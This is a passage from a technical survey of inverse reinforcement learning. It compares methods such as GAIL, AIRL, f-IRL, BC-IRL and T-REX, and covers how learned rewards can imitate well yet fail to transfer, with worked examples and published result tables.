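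A single rewiring still leaves four of the nine pairs untested. A soft-optimal demonstrator's choices reveal only differences in value between the available options, so a new wiring must share at least one pair with those already tested to make its values comparable with theirs. The original wiring covers three pairs, and each new one can then add at most two. A learner who makes no assumption about whether buttons or rooms matter therefore needs at least four wirings to determine the whole reward up to a constant, even with unlimited recordings and a known temperature. A learner who assumes that only the rooms matter needs only one wiring.

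## Good imitation with a wrong reward

The button reward in the corridor was an artificial example, but widely used methods can learn very similar rewards. A method can copy a demonstrator well without needing a correct reward, or it can learn a reward for the demonstrator's habits themselves. Even a method that avoids both problems has little evidence about the reward in states that nobody visits during training.

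### Matching totals under every reward at once

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of features follows from a short inequality. There are k features, each between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Let w be the weights and μ(π) the discounted feature totals that a policy π collects on average. The policy's return is then w·μ(π), which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. If π_D is the demonstrator's policy and π the learned one,

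| w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_D) | ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_D)‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_D)‖

The left-hand side is the difference in return, and double bars denote the length of a vector. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The final bound does not depend on the weights, so a learner whose feature totals are within ε of the demonstrator's has a return within ε of the demonstrator's under every permitted choice of weights, including the true one.

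Suppose a driver collects discounted totals of 6.0 for speed and 8.0 for safe distance, and the learner collects 5.9 and 8.1. The difference between the two pairs has length √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14. The learner earns 0.1 less than the driver if the driver cares only about speed, and 0.1 more if the driver cares only about distance. An engineer would be happy with the learner in both cases, but could not tell from the close match alone which of the two the driver cares about.

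The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to its collection. It stops when the margin is at most ε. The engineer can then pick one policy by hand or use a mixture, drawing a policy at random before each journey and following it to the end. Each policy in the mixture came from a different reward, and the algorithm does not identify any of these rewards as the demonstrator's.

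In a simpler version of the algorithm, the reward weights in each round are the remaining gap in feature totals between the demonstrator and the best mixture so far. The weights shrink as the match improves, and a perfect match would make the reward zero everywhere.

Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k / δ)

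With five features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a worst-case figure of about 21,000 demonstrations for a tolerance of 0.5 on returns that cannot exceed 10. The choice of features is a more practical weakness, because the learner may do badly on anything the engineer left out. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features, the additional loss is at most proportional to the largest difference.

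### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed the dependence on chosen features. Their analysis in effect treats each state-action pair as a separate feature. The feature totals are then the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state, which they call the occupancy measure. For any reward on states and actions, a policy's return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so a policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure earns the demonstrator's return under every such reward.

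Ho and Ermon prove that if maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning places no restriction or penalty on the reward, a learner that optimises the recovered reward visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator. In their proof the reward is a Lagrange multiplier, whose value for each pair rises or falls until the learner's visits equal the demonstrator's. They also observe that researchers often judge inverse reinforcement learning by the actions that a recovered reward leads to, and ask why a learner whose real goal is imitation should spend computation on recovering a reward at all.

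Their method, GAIL, trains the policy directly. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner, and the learner tries to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's. If ρ_D and ρ_π are the shares of steps on which the demonstrator and the learner produce a given pair, the best possible discriminator outputs

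d = ρ_D / (ρ_D + ρ_π)

Suppose a pair makes up 30 per cent of the demonstrator's steps and 10 per cent of the learner's. Then d = 0.75. If the learner's training signal is log d − log(1 − d), as in a related method described below, the signal for this pair is log 3 ≈ 1.10. Once the learner also reaches 30 per cent, d is 0.5 and the signal is 0. If the learner overshoots to 60 per cent, the signal falls to −0.69. The demonstrator's goal has not changed, so the signal measures the learner's current shortfall rather than the value of the pair.

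At the end of ideal training, the discriminator outputs one half for every state-action pair, and the signal is zero everywhere. Fu and colleagues say this is why GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. A new policy trained on it could learn only from the discriminator's remaining errors. This is not a flaw in GAIL as an imitation method, since Ho and Ermon set out only to learn a policy.

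### The advantage as a reward

AIRL, the adversarial method that Fu and colleagues introduced, keeps a reward by giving the discriminator a particular form:

d = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

π is the learner's current policy, which the program already knows, and f is the part that it has to learn. The training signal log d − log(1 − d) simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Summed over a trajectory, this is the return under f plus the usual bonus for entropy, so the learner is doing ordinary soft-optimal reinforcement learning with f as its reward.

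When the learner has become identical to the demonstrator and the discriminator is at its best, d is again one half everywhere. This now requires exp f(s, a) to equal the demonstrator's probability of the action, so

f(s, a) = log π_D(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage, Q − V, measures how good an action is compared with the soft value of the state, given that the agent behaves as the demonstrator does from then on. It is also the myopic reward that reproduces a cloned policy. With an unrestricted f and perfect training, AIRL therefore outputs a cloned policy written as a reward.

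For example, a demonstrator in a maze passes a wall on its left side and steps left 95 per cent of the time at the start. The advantage, used as a reward, is log 0.95 = −0.05 for stepping left and log 0.05 = −3.0 for stepping right. If someone then blocks the left passage, these values don't change, so a new policy still earns more at the start for stepping left into the blockage.

The derivation also describes only the end point of training. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi et al., 2020) shows that AIRL's updates coincide with maximum-likelihood updates only when the learner has already matched the demonstrator's policy and the discriminator is optimal. Before then, AIRL may be optimizing a biased objective, so a run that stops early or never converges is not guaranteed to recover even the advantage.

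### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate shaping term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The program keeps g as the recovered reward and discards h, which is meant to absorb everything specific to the training environment. The paper proves that h does this under four conditions: the true reward r depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, training reaches the optimum, and the environment has a property the paper calls decomposability.

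With deterministic dynamics, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting f equal to it and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ( V(s′) − h(s′) )

The left-hand side depends only on the current state, so V − h must be the same in every possible next state. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step. Decomposability means that chains of such links connect all the states. V − h is therefore the same in every state, so g equals r plus a constant.

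A chessboard lacks this property if the agent must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. The agent then alternates between black and white squares, so no chain links the two colours. With γ = 0.9, a recovered reward could add 1.9 to every black square and subtract 1.9 from every white one. Over an endless journey from a black square, these changes add up to 1.9 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …) = 1 whatever route the agent takes, so they do not affect its behaviour. But if a later version of the game lets the agent stand still, it can collect an extra 1.9 per step by waiting on a black square. Fu and colleagues mention allowing the agent to stay put in every state as one way to satisfy their condition, since the next square can then be either the current one or a neighbour, which links the two colours.

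A related theorem of theirs also covers random dynamics and applies to any state-only reward, however the learner found it. If such a reward produces the demonstrator's soft-optimal policy in one decomposable environment, and the true reward is also state-only, the two rewards differ by a constant and lead to the same policy under all dynamics. The theorem assumes that the policies agree in every state, but recordings cover only the states the demonstrator reached, so a finite experiment cannot confirm agreement in the others.

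They also state the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is too strong, because potential shaping computed from the actual next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. Their counterexample attaches the shaping to actions. Action a leads to a state from which the return trip gives a reward of +1, and action b leads to one from which it gives −1. The shaped reward gives these amounts earlier, for the actions themselves. If the two actions then swap destinations, the shaped reward still gives +1 for action a, although the original reward for that round trip is now −1. The counterexample does rule out rewards that fix the value of an action in advance, which is also the fault in the rewired corridor.

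### What AIRL achieved in 2018

Fu and colleagues first tested imitation in the original environments. They trained a demonstrator on the true reward of each simulated task and gave every method 50 demonstrations. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. The scores are mean returns under the true reward over five runs.

| Task | Random actions | Demonstrator | AIRL, state-action reward | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL | GAN-GCL |
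|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | −670.7 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | −10.6 |
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −261.5 |

The state-action version of AIRL did better than the state-only version on all four tasks. The gap was largest on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, where the state-action reward gave a normalised return of 1.01 and the state-only reward gave 0.67. This may be partly because the standard Half-Cheetah reward includes a small penalty for large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot express directly. An engineer choosing by imitation performance would have picked the state-action reward, or GAIL.

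They then changed the environment and trained new policies on the recovered rewards. In one task, a point had to get past a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The opening was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the other task, they disabled and shrank two front legs of a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
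|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only version of AIRL now does better than the state-action version, reversing their earlier order. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that the demonstrator never used. With the state-action reward, it did not move forwards at all. In the maze, the state-action reward encouraged the route that the wall now blocked, as expected from the argument about the advantage.

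The state-only reward came close to the true one in the maze but reached less than half its return on the ant. The experiment changed both the environment and the way the policy learned, so the difference between the tables should not be attributed to the environment alone. The imitation scores belong to policies trained alongside their rewards from the start, while the transfer scores of AIRL and GAN-GCL belong to new policies that had only the finished reward.

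### A new policy in the old maze

Gleave and colleagues separated the two changes by training new policies on each recovered reward in the same kind of maze, once with the wall in its original place and once with it moved. For comparison, they included a reward fitted directly to labels of the true reward and another learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The EPIC distances below use steps from random actions.

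| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | none | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | none | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | none | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

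Both AIRL policies imitated the expert very well, and the one trained alongside the state-action reward did slightly better than a policy trained on the true reward. Yet a new policy trained from scratch on the same learned reward in the same maze got a return of only about −30. Restricting the reward to depend only on state, which had worked well in 2018, made little difference. The failure was just as bad with the wall in its original place, so moving the wall cannot be the cause.

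Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the steps that the original policy took but not on the steps of a policy still learning. The training procedure makes this likely. Early on, the learner visits bad states and the discriminator lowers the reward there. Later the learner stays close to the demonstrator's route, and updates made for that route can alter the reward elsewhere. A new policy starts by visiting bad states again, where the reward no longer guides it. Fu and colleagues had described the same problem in an appendix, writing that a reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy and become hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce the problem, they kept samples from the previous 20 rounds of training for the discriminator.

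Gleave and colleagues do not list this precaution among their settings for AIRL, so it may explain part of the conflict with the 2018 result. The state-only reward in the 2018 maze was also a linear function of the state. Such a function changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so it cannot form a narrow ridge along the demonstrator's path. The 2020 reward was a neural network with two hidden layers, which can form one. The teams also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO in 2018 and PPO in 2020, and Fu's team searched for its settings while Gleave's mostly kept the defaults of an existing implementation. Bad luck is a less likely explanation, since Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest true return. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so the conflict remains unresolved. The linear reward seems the most plausible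 explanation, but relying on one would limit AIRL to tasks in which a linear reward is good enough.

A poor return after retraining can mean either that the reward is wrong or that the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward. In this maze, the EPIC distances suggest that the reward was wrong. Computing them involves no retraining, and they were roughly ten times as large for AIRL as for the other two learned rewards. New policies trained without difficulty on those two rewards here, but McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that rewards learned from preferences can fail in the same way.

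### Rewards that survive retraining

Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to produce a reward that can train a new policy. It compares how often the demonstrator and the learner visit each state, and raises the reward along trajectories through states that the demonstrator visits relatively more often. A discriminator may help estimate the ratio of visits, but the policy trains on the learned reward. If the method succeeds, the soft-optimal policy for the final reward visits each state as often as the demonstrator does. The reward depends only on the state, so Fu's theorem applies without a separate shaping network.

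On four simulated robots, with one demonstration each, new policies trained from scratch on f-IRL's rewards reached between 82 and 102 per cent of the demonstrator's return. A maximum entropy method with a neural-network reward did almost as well, at 79 to 96 per cent. The failure in the maze is therefore not a general property of inverse reinforcement learning, or even of neural-network rewards. On the ant, the maximum entropy reward was better than the policy trained alongside it, which reached only 54 per cent of the demonstrator's return. A new policy trained on that reward reached 79 per cent.

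On the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues obtained 141.1 for f-IRL and 145.5 for the maximum entropy method, slightly above AIRL's 130.3. With up to 50 demonstrations, the best run of f-IRL reached 232.5, against 315.5 for the true reward. The AIRL figure is the one published in 2018, because they ran AIRL themselves and could not match it. (They also copied −29.9 as GAIL's score on the ant, which is its score in the maze. The ant score was −58.8.)

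AIRL imitated poorly in these experiments, despite extensive tuning. It reached 19 per cent of the demonstrator's return on Half-Cheetah and almost nothing on the other three robots. The experiments used SAC, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, in place of TRPO to make the comparison fair. A new policy trained on AIRL's Half-Cheetah reward scored −0.03 times the demonstrator's return, but since the original policy was also poor, this is little evidence about good imitation with a wrong reward. AIRL's poor performance here does suggest that its published results depend heavily on the details of the implementation.

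### Rewards that fit only the recorded paths

Retraining in the original setting is a weak test, because the new policy starts where the demonstrator started. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) moved the starting points. In their simplest task, a point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane, and four demonstrations approach the centre from different directions. The scores are squared distances between the point's final position and the goal, so lower is better. "Exact maximum entropy" divides the plane into cells and computes the model's probabilities exactly, while guided cost learning estimates them from samples.

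| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning is the clearest case of good imitation with an unusable reward. Its original policy reached the goal exactly, but a new policy trained on the learned reward ended far from the goal from the same starting points. AIRL and f-IRL passed this retraining test and failed only from new starting points. AIRL may have done better here than in Gleave's maze because the starting points are close to the recorded paths and there is no wall to get around.

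A map of AIRL's reward shows the reason for the failure. The reward is high along the four demonstrations, which together form an X, and uniformly low elsewhere, so a policy that starts between the arms of the X gets no indication of where to go. Szot and colleagues call this overfitting to the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon had anticipated the same problem in their analysis of exact matching. A finite set of recordings contains no example of most state-action pairs in a large environment, so a learner that matched the recordings exactly would have to avoid all of these pairs only because the data lacks them.

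However, the X peaks near the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, it got within 0.08 of the goal, as close as the original policy. AIRL's failure from new starts was therefore mostly due to slow learning, since the best policy for its reward was nearly right. Someone with enough computing power could have used that reward. The scores also come from only three runs and vary a good deal, with a standard error of 0.78 on AIRL's 0.53.

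BC-IRL uses an imitation criterion to find a better reward. In each round, the policy takes one learning step on the current reward. The program then compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the recorded states and works backwards through the learning step to find how the reward should change to bring the two closer. The reward has to be useful wherever the policy explores, or the step will not improve the match. In the simple task, the learned reward is shaped like a bowl centred on the goal and guides the point there from any direction.

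Szot and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated robot arm that must bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. They used 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides, then drew new targets from larger cubes. In the original cube, new policies trained with BC-IRL's reward succeeded every time, and those trained with AIRL's succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

| Side of the target cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | AIRL's original policy | Cloned policy |
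|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

At 40 cm, AIRL's reward was far more useful than its policy, which is the intended benefit of inverse reinforcement learning. At 55 cm that benefit was gone, and training on the reward was no better than copying the demonstrator's actions. A reward can therefore be accurate enough for small changes but not for larger ones, and we can't tell where the limit is from a near-perfect score in the original cube.

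### Wrong rewards that keep working

A wrong reward need not lead to bad behaviour in a new environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) studied rewards that neural networks had learned without inverse reinforcement learning, from recordings in which every step was labelled with the true reward. Any errors therefore came from what the networks inferred from the recordings, not from ambiguity in the demonstrator's behaviour.

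One of Michaud and colleagues' tasks is a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block in one of two corners, which hides the block. They measured how sensitive the learned reward was to each pixel and found that it depended mainly on the picture after the move. They guessed that the reward network output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. To test this, they made pictures that could not occur in the game. When they removed the goal block, the network output almost 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they put a block in each corner and the agent on one of them, it output almost 0. With many blocks, its output was strongly negative.

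The network had learned to reward the absence of goals. In a new version of the grid with a goal in each corner, its outputs were clearly wrong, but policies trained on them still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal always hid one block, which increased the learned reward, and only this difference mattered for the policy. The error would become serious if the grid also contained an object that removed all the goals. An agent trained on the learned reward would then go to that object and earn no true reward.

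A similar shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network responded mainly to the score display. With the score hidden, the learned reward became noisy, yet a policy trained on it still did about as well as before. In Breakout, the score display changes one step after the agent scores, so it would not have helped the network, which responded to the ball instead.

These results are evidence against treating successful transfer as proof of a correct reward. The second goal block was a real change to the environment, yet the wrong reward still transferred successfully. Editing the inputs by hand exposed the error more directly than any of the trained policies did, but it required a good guess about what the network had learned.

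### Recent comparisons

The problem that AIRL, GAIL and f-IRL illustrate persists in newer work. In the 2026 study of Arctic shipping, the reward model that best predicted held-out choices was unreliable for training new agents.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, avoid alternating between reward and policy, which causes trouble in adversarial training. They first fit a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. This policy estimates how the logarithm of an action's probability changes as the action changes. For a soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since V does not depend on the action, Q has the same slope with respect to the action as log π. The method reconstructs Q from these slopes, then computes the reward as Q minus the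 discounted value of the next state.

The slopes determine Q only up to an unknown constant b(s) for each state. Adding b(s) to Q changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping. The demonstrations cannot determine b, so Chen and colleagues choose the b that keeps the implied rewards small and gives states that end the task a value of zero.

On six maze and robot tasks, they compared recovered and true rewards on the same state-action pairs. The correlation averaged 0.77 for their method and 0.66 for AIRL, and the rank correlation was 0.85 and 0.74, respectively. AIRL's lowest score was 0.44, in a simulated kitchen. These correlations are not corrected for shaping, so AIRL's scores may partly reflect harmless differences between the recovered and true rewards. For the mazes and the kitchen, they also trained new policies on their recovered rewards, and report the best or nearly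 the best results in most settings. That test is less sensitive to shaping, but it cannot show that a reward is right beyond the states the new policies reached.

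## A right reward with poor imitation

A correct reward can lead to poor imitation in two ways. The learning algorithm may fail to find a good policy for that reward. Or it may find one that differs from the demonstrator's behavior because the demonstrator was not acting optimally.

### When the learning algorithm fails

Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and reaching the exit requires the correct turn at each of 20 forks. A policy that turns at random reaches the exit about once in a million attempts. After 10,000 attempts, the algorithm has almost certainly received no reward, so it has no basis for preferring one policy to another. Even if this is the true reward, the trained policy is no better than chance. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative of the "rollout method", which judges a reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Potential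 shaping can solve this by rewarding each correct turn. The EPIC distance between the shaped and sparse rewards is zero, although only the shaped reward can train a policy in the time available.

The remedy is a control, a policy π_c that the same algorithm learns from the true reward with the same settings and the same amount of training. The expected value difference then splits into two parts:

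J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − J(π_c) ] + [ J(π_c) − J(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the loss the algorithm incurs even with the right reward, and only the second depends on the recovered reward. If the best policy earns 50 points, the control earns 20 and the tested policy earns 18, the algorithm accounts for 30 of the 32 points lost.

Another check is to score both the trained policy and the demonstrations under the recovered reward. If the demonstrations earn more, the algorithm has failed to find a policy that does as well as the demonstrator's under that reward. If the trained policy earns more recovered reward but less true reward than the demonstrations, the recovered reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

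A policy trained on a learned reward can do better than the control, because an imperfect reward can be easier to learn from than the true one. In Gleave and colleagues' maze with the moved wall, the policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons outperformed the control.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how this happens when a language model trains on a reward. If the outputs that the model currently tends to produce all earn nearly the same reward, the algorithm gets almost no signal about how to change the model. They prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement, and this limit rises tenfold when the reward's variance over those outputs falls a thousandfold.

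In one experiment, Razin and colleagues compressed the true reward so that it still ranked every pair of outputs correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Training on it was slower than training on reward models that ranked 59 to 66 per cent of the model's own outputs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an inaccurate reward model even worked better than training on the uncompressed true reward. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse. An experimenter should therefore make the comparison with the control at several training lengths. Both policies should also start from the same point, because the best reward model varied with the starting model.

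### As good as the demonstrator, or the same

For example, a commuter wants to get home quickly and can take a 20-minute road or a 30-minute one. Out of habit, the commuter takes the slower road on 70 per cent of days. The true reward is −1 per minute, so the commuter's average return is −27. The table compares three learners, with the temperature set to 1 for the two that use a reward.

| Learner | True return | Expected value difference | Shortfall against the commuter | Absolute gap from the commuter | Action agreement | Log-likelihood |
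|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | −20 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30% | −7.00 |
| Cloned policy | −27 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 70% | −0.61 |
| Correct reward with its sign reversed | −30 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 70% | −3.00 |

The shortfall counts only losses, so it tests whether the learner does at least as well as the commuter. The absolute gap, action agreement and log-likelihood test whether the learner matches the commuter, and the correct reward ranks last on all three, below even the reversed reward.

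Fitting the temperature does not help here, although it did for the tenfold reward in the corridor. At any temperature, the correct reward makes the fast road at least as likely as the slow one, so its best possible score is the −0.69 given by an even split. A wrong reward that values the slow road 0.85 more than the fast one scores −0.61, so maximum likelihood would select it. If the commuter took the slow road on only 30 per cent of days, the correct reward would fit exactly at a temperature of about 12, because the mistake would then be the less likely choice.

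### Beating the demonstrator when the signs are known

Under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner can do hardly any better or worse than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the limit on doing better by assuming that the engineer knows the sign of each reward weight. An engineer may not know how much a driver values speed relative to safe distance, but may be sure that more of either is good.

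They treat learning as a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent then picks the weights w that make the learner look worst against the demonstrator. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(π_D) ]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage is smallest. A learner with a positive advantage on every feature therefore beats the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

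Suppose one policy scores 1.5 higher than the demonstrator on speed but 0.3 lower on safe distance, and another scores 0.5 lower on speed but 0.9 higher on safe distance. Neither is certain to be better than the demonstrator. Choosing between them by coin toss before each journey gives an average advantage of 0.5 on speed and 0.3 on safe distance, so the mixture is better under every permitted reward.

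The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the learner can then use the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. If the signs are unknown, the engineer must include each feature and its negative. Any extra speed then counts as a loss under the negative feature, so v* is zero and the learner has to mimic the demonstrator.

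The algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, reduces the weight of features on which that policy does well relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. It outputs an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Syed and Schapire tested it in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Matching feature totals | Syed and Schapire's method |
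|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions | Fast, 0.5 collisions |
| Slow, tries to hit cars and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 departures per second | The same | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |
| None | None | Not applicable | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |

The method gave the same results with the bad driver as with no driver, which suggests that the improvement came from the signs of the reward weights and not from the demonstrations. The method also does not recover the weights, since the opponent chooses them to be unfavourable to the learner.

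Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, apply a similar one-sided standard to each demonstration instead of the average. They assume that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough. With features that measure costs, their "subdominance" is

Σₖ max( 0, αₖ( fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration) ) + 1 )

Subdominance is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration on every feature by at least 1/αₖ. For example, suppose a person lands a simulated spacecraft 1.0 from the centre of the pad, and α is 2. A learner that lands 0.8 away has a penalty of 0.6, and one that lands 0.4 away has none. If the person prefers lower values of every feature, a landing with zero subdominance is acceptable to anyone who accepted the demonstration. Training the policy directly on subdominance requires no recovered reward.

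### What rankings add

Even a perfect demonstrator's behaviour can leave much of the reward unknown. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove that a reward can make the expert's choice optimal while valuing two worse options equally, even though one is far worse than the other. To address this, they include poorer demonstrators, sort all the demonstrators into ranks, and choose weights that put the widest margins between the feature totals of neighbouring ranks.

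They illustrated this on a 16 by 16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones but the best policy did not show this difference. When they added three ranks of poorer demonstrators, their method recovered the preference for even rows, and its policies outperformed those of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by at least 20 per cent. In a study in Hangzhou, they ranked taxi drivers by the share of the day each spent driving without a passenger.

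Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, extended learning from rankings to neural-network rewards. Their method, T-REX, models the probability that recording j ranks above recording i as

P(j above i) = exp R(j) / ( exp R(i) + exp R(j) )

R is the total recovered reward along a recording. If two recordings have totals of 3 and 1, the first has an 88 per cent probability of being ranked above the second. T-REX adjusts the reward until the given ranking is as probable as possible, and only then trains a policy. The zero reward gives every comparison a probability of one half, so it fits a strict ranking less well than a reward that agrees with the ranking.

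T-REX can surpass its demonstrations because it learns a reward that explains why some are better than others. If robots run at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and are ranked from worst to best in that order, a reward equal to speed fits the ranking and encourages running faster than 3. But a reward that peaks at 3 fits the ranking equally well, so the behaviour beyond the best demonstration depends on which shape of reward the network tends to learn.

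Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games, using 12 recordings from partly trained agents. They ranked the recordings by true score, then repeated the test with rankings from paid workers who watched pairs of videos. The T-REX scores are averages for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
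| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with true rankings, and in five with workers' rankings. The workers ordered only 59 per cent of Enduro pairs correctly.

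The largest improvement, on Q*bert, is poor evidence of reward recovery. When Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on other recordings, the Q*bert reward extrapolated badly. The policy trained on it had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, a method that appeared in no demonstration.

The T-REX robot tests include a control trained on the true reward. Using the worst demonstrations for Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 for the best demonstration and 15.9 for the control. Using the best set of demonstrations for Half-Cheetah, it travelled 143 units, compared with 90 for the best demonstration and 199 for the control. The same algorithm did much better on Half-Cheetah with the true reward, so the remaining shortfall comes from the learned reward.

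In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, it is

J(π*) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the recovered reward for any state, and d is the largest difference in any feature total between the best policy and the learned one. With γ = 0.9, e = 0.1 and d = 1, the demonstrator's return must be more than 3 below the best return. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, while reward errors and optimisation errors make beating the demonstrator harder.

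Their method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, makes the clone's actions increasingly random, and ranks the noisier recordings lower. It beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. To check that D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, they also trained policies on a reward of 1 per time step. D-REX did better than these policies in every game except Pong.

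### Ranked demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) used T-REX to label fixed datasets with rewards, then trained policies on them without further practice in the environment. Across 12 robot datasets and a video game, the policies' normalised scores totalled 1,052, compared with 1,026 for policies trained on the true reward and 616 for cloning. However, the total uses the best result from four ranking fractions for each robot dataset. With the same fraction for all 12, the robot total is between 960 and 987, slightly below the true reward's 992. The rankings also came from true returns, not from people.

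Sestini and colleagues included constant and random rewards as further controls. On recordings of an expert Hopper, training with a constant reward scored 95, against 110 with the true reward. Their learning algorithm also imitates recorded actions, so a high score on expert data is weak evidence that the reward is correct.

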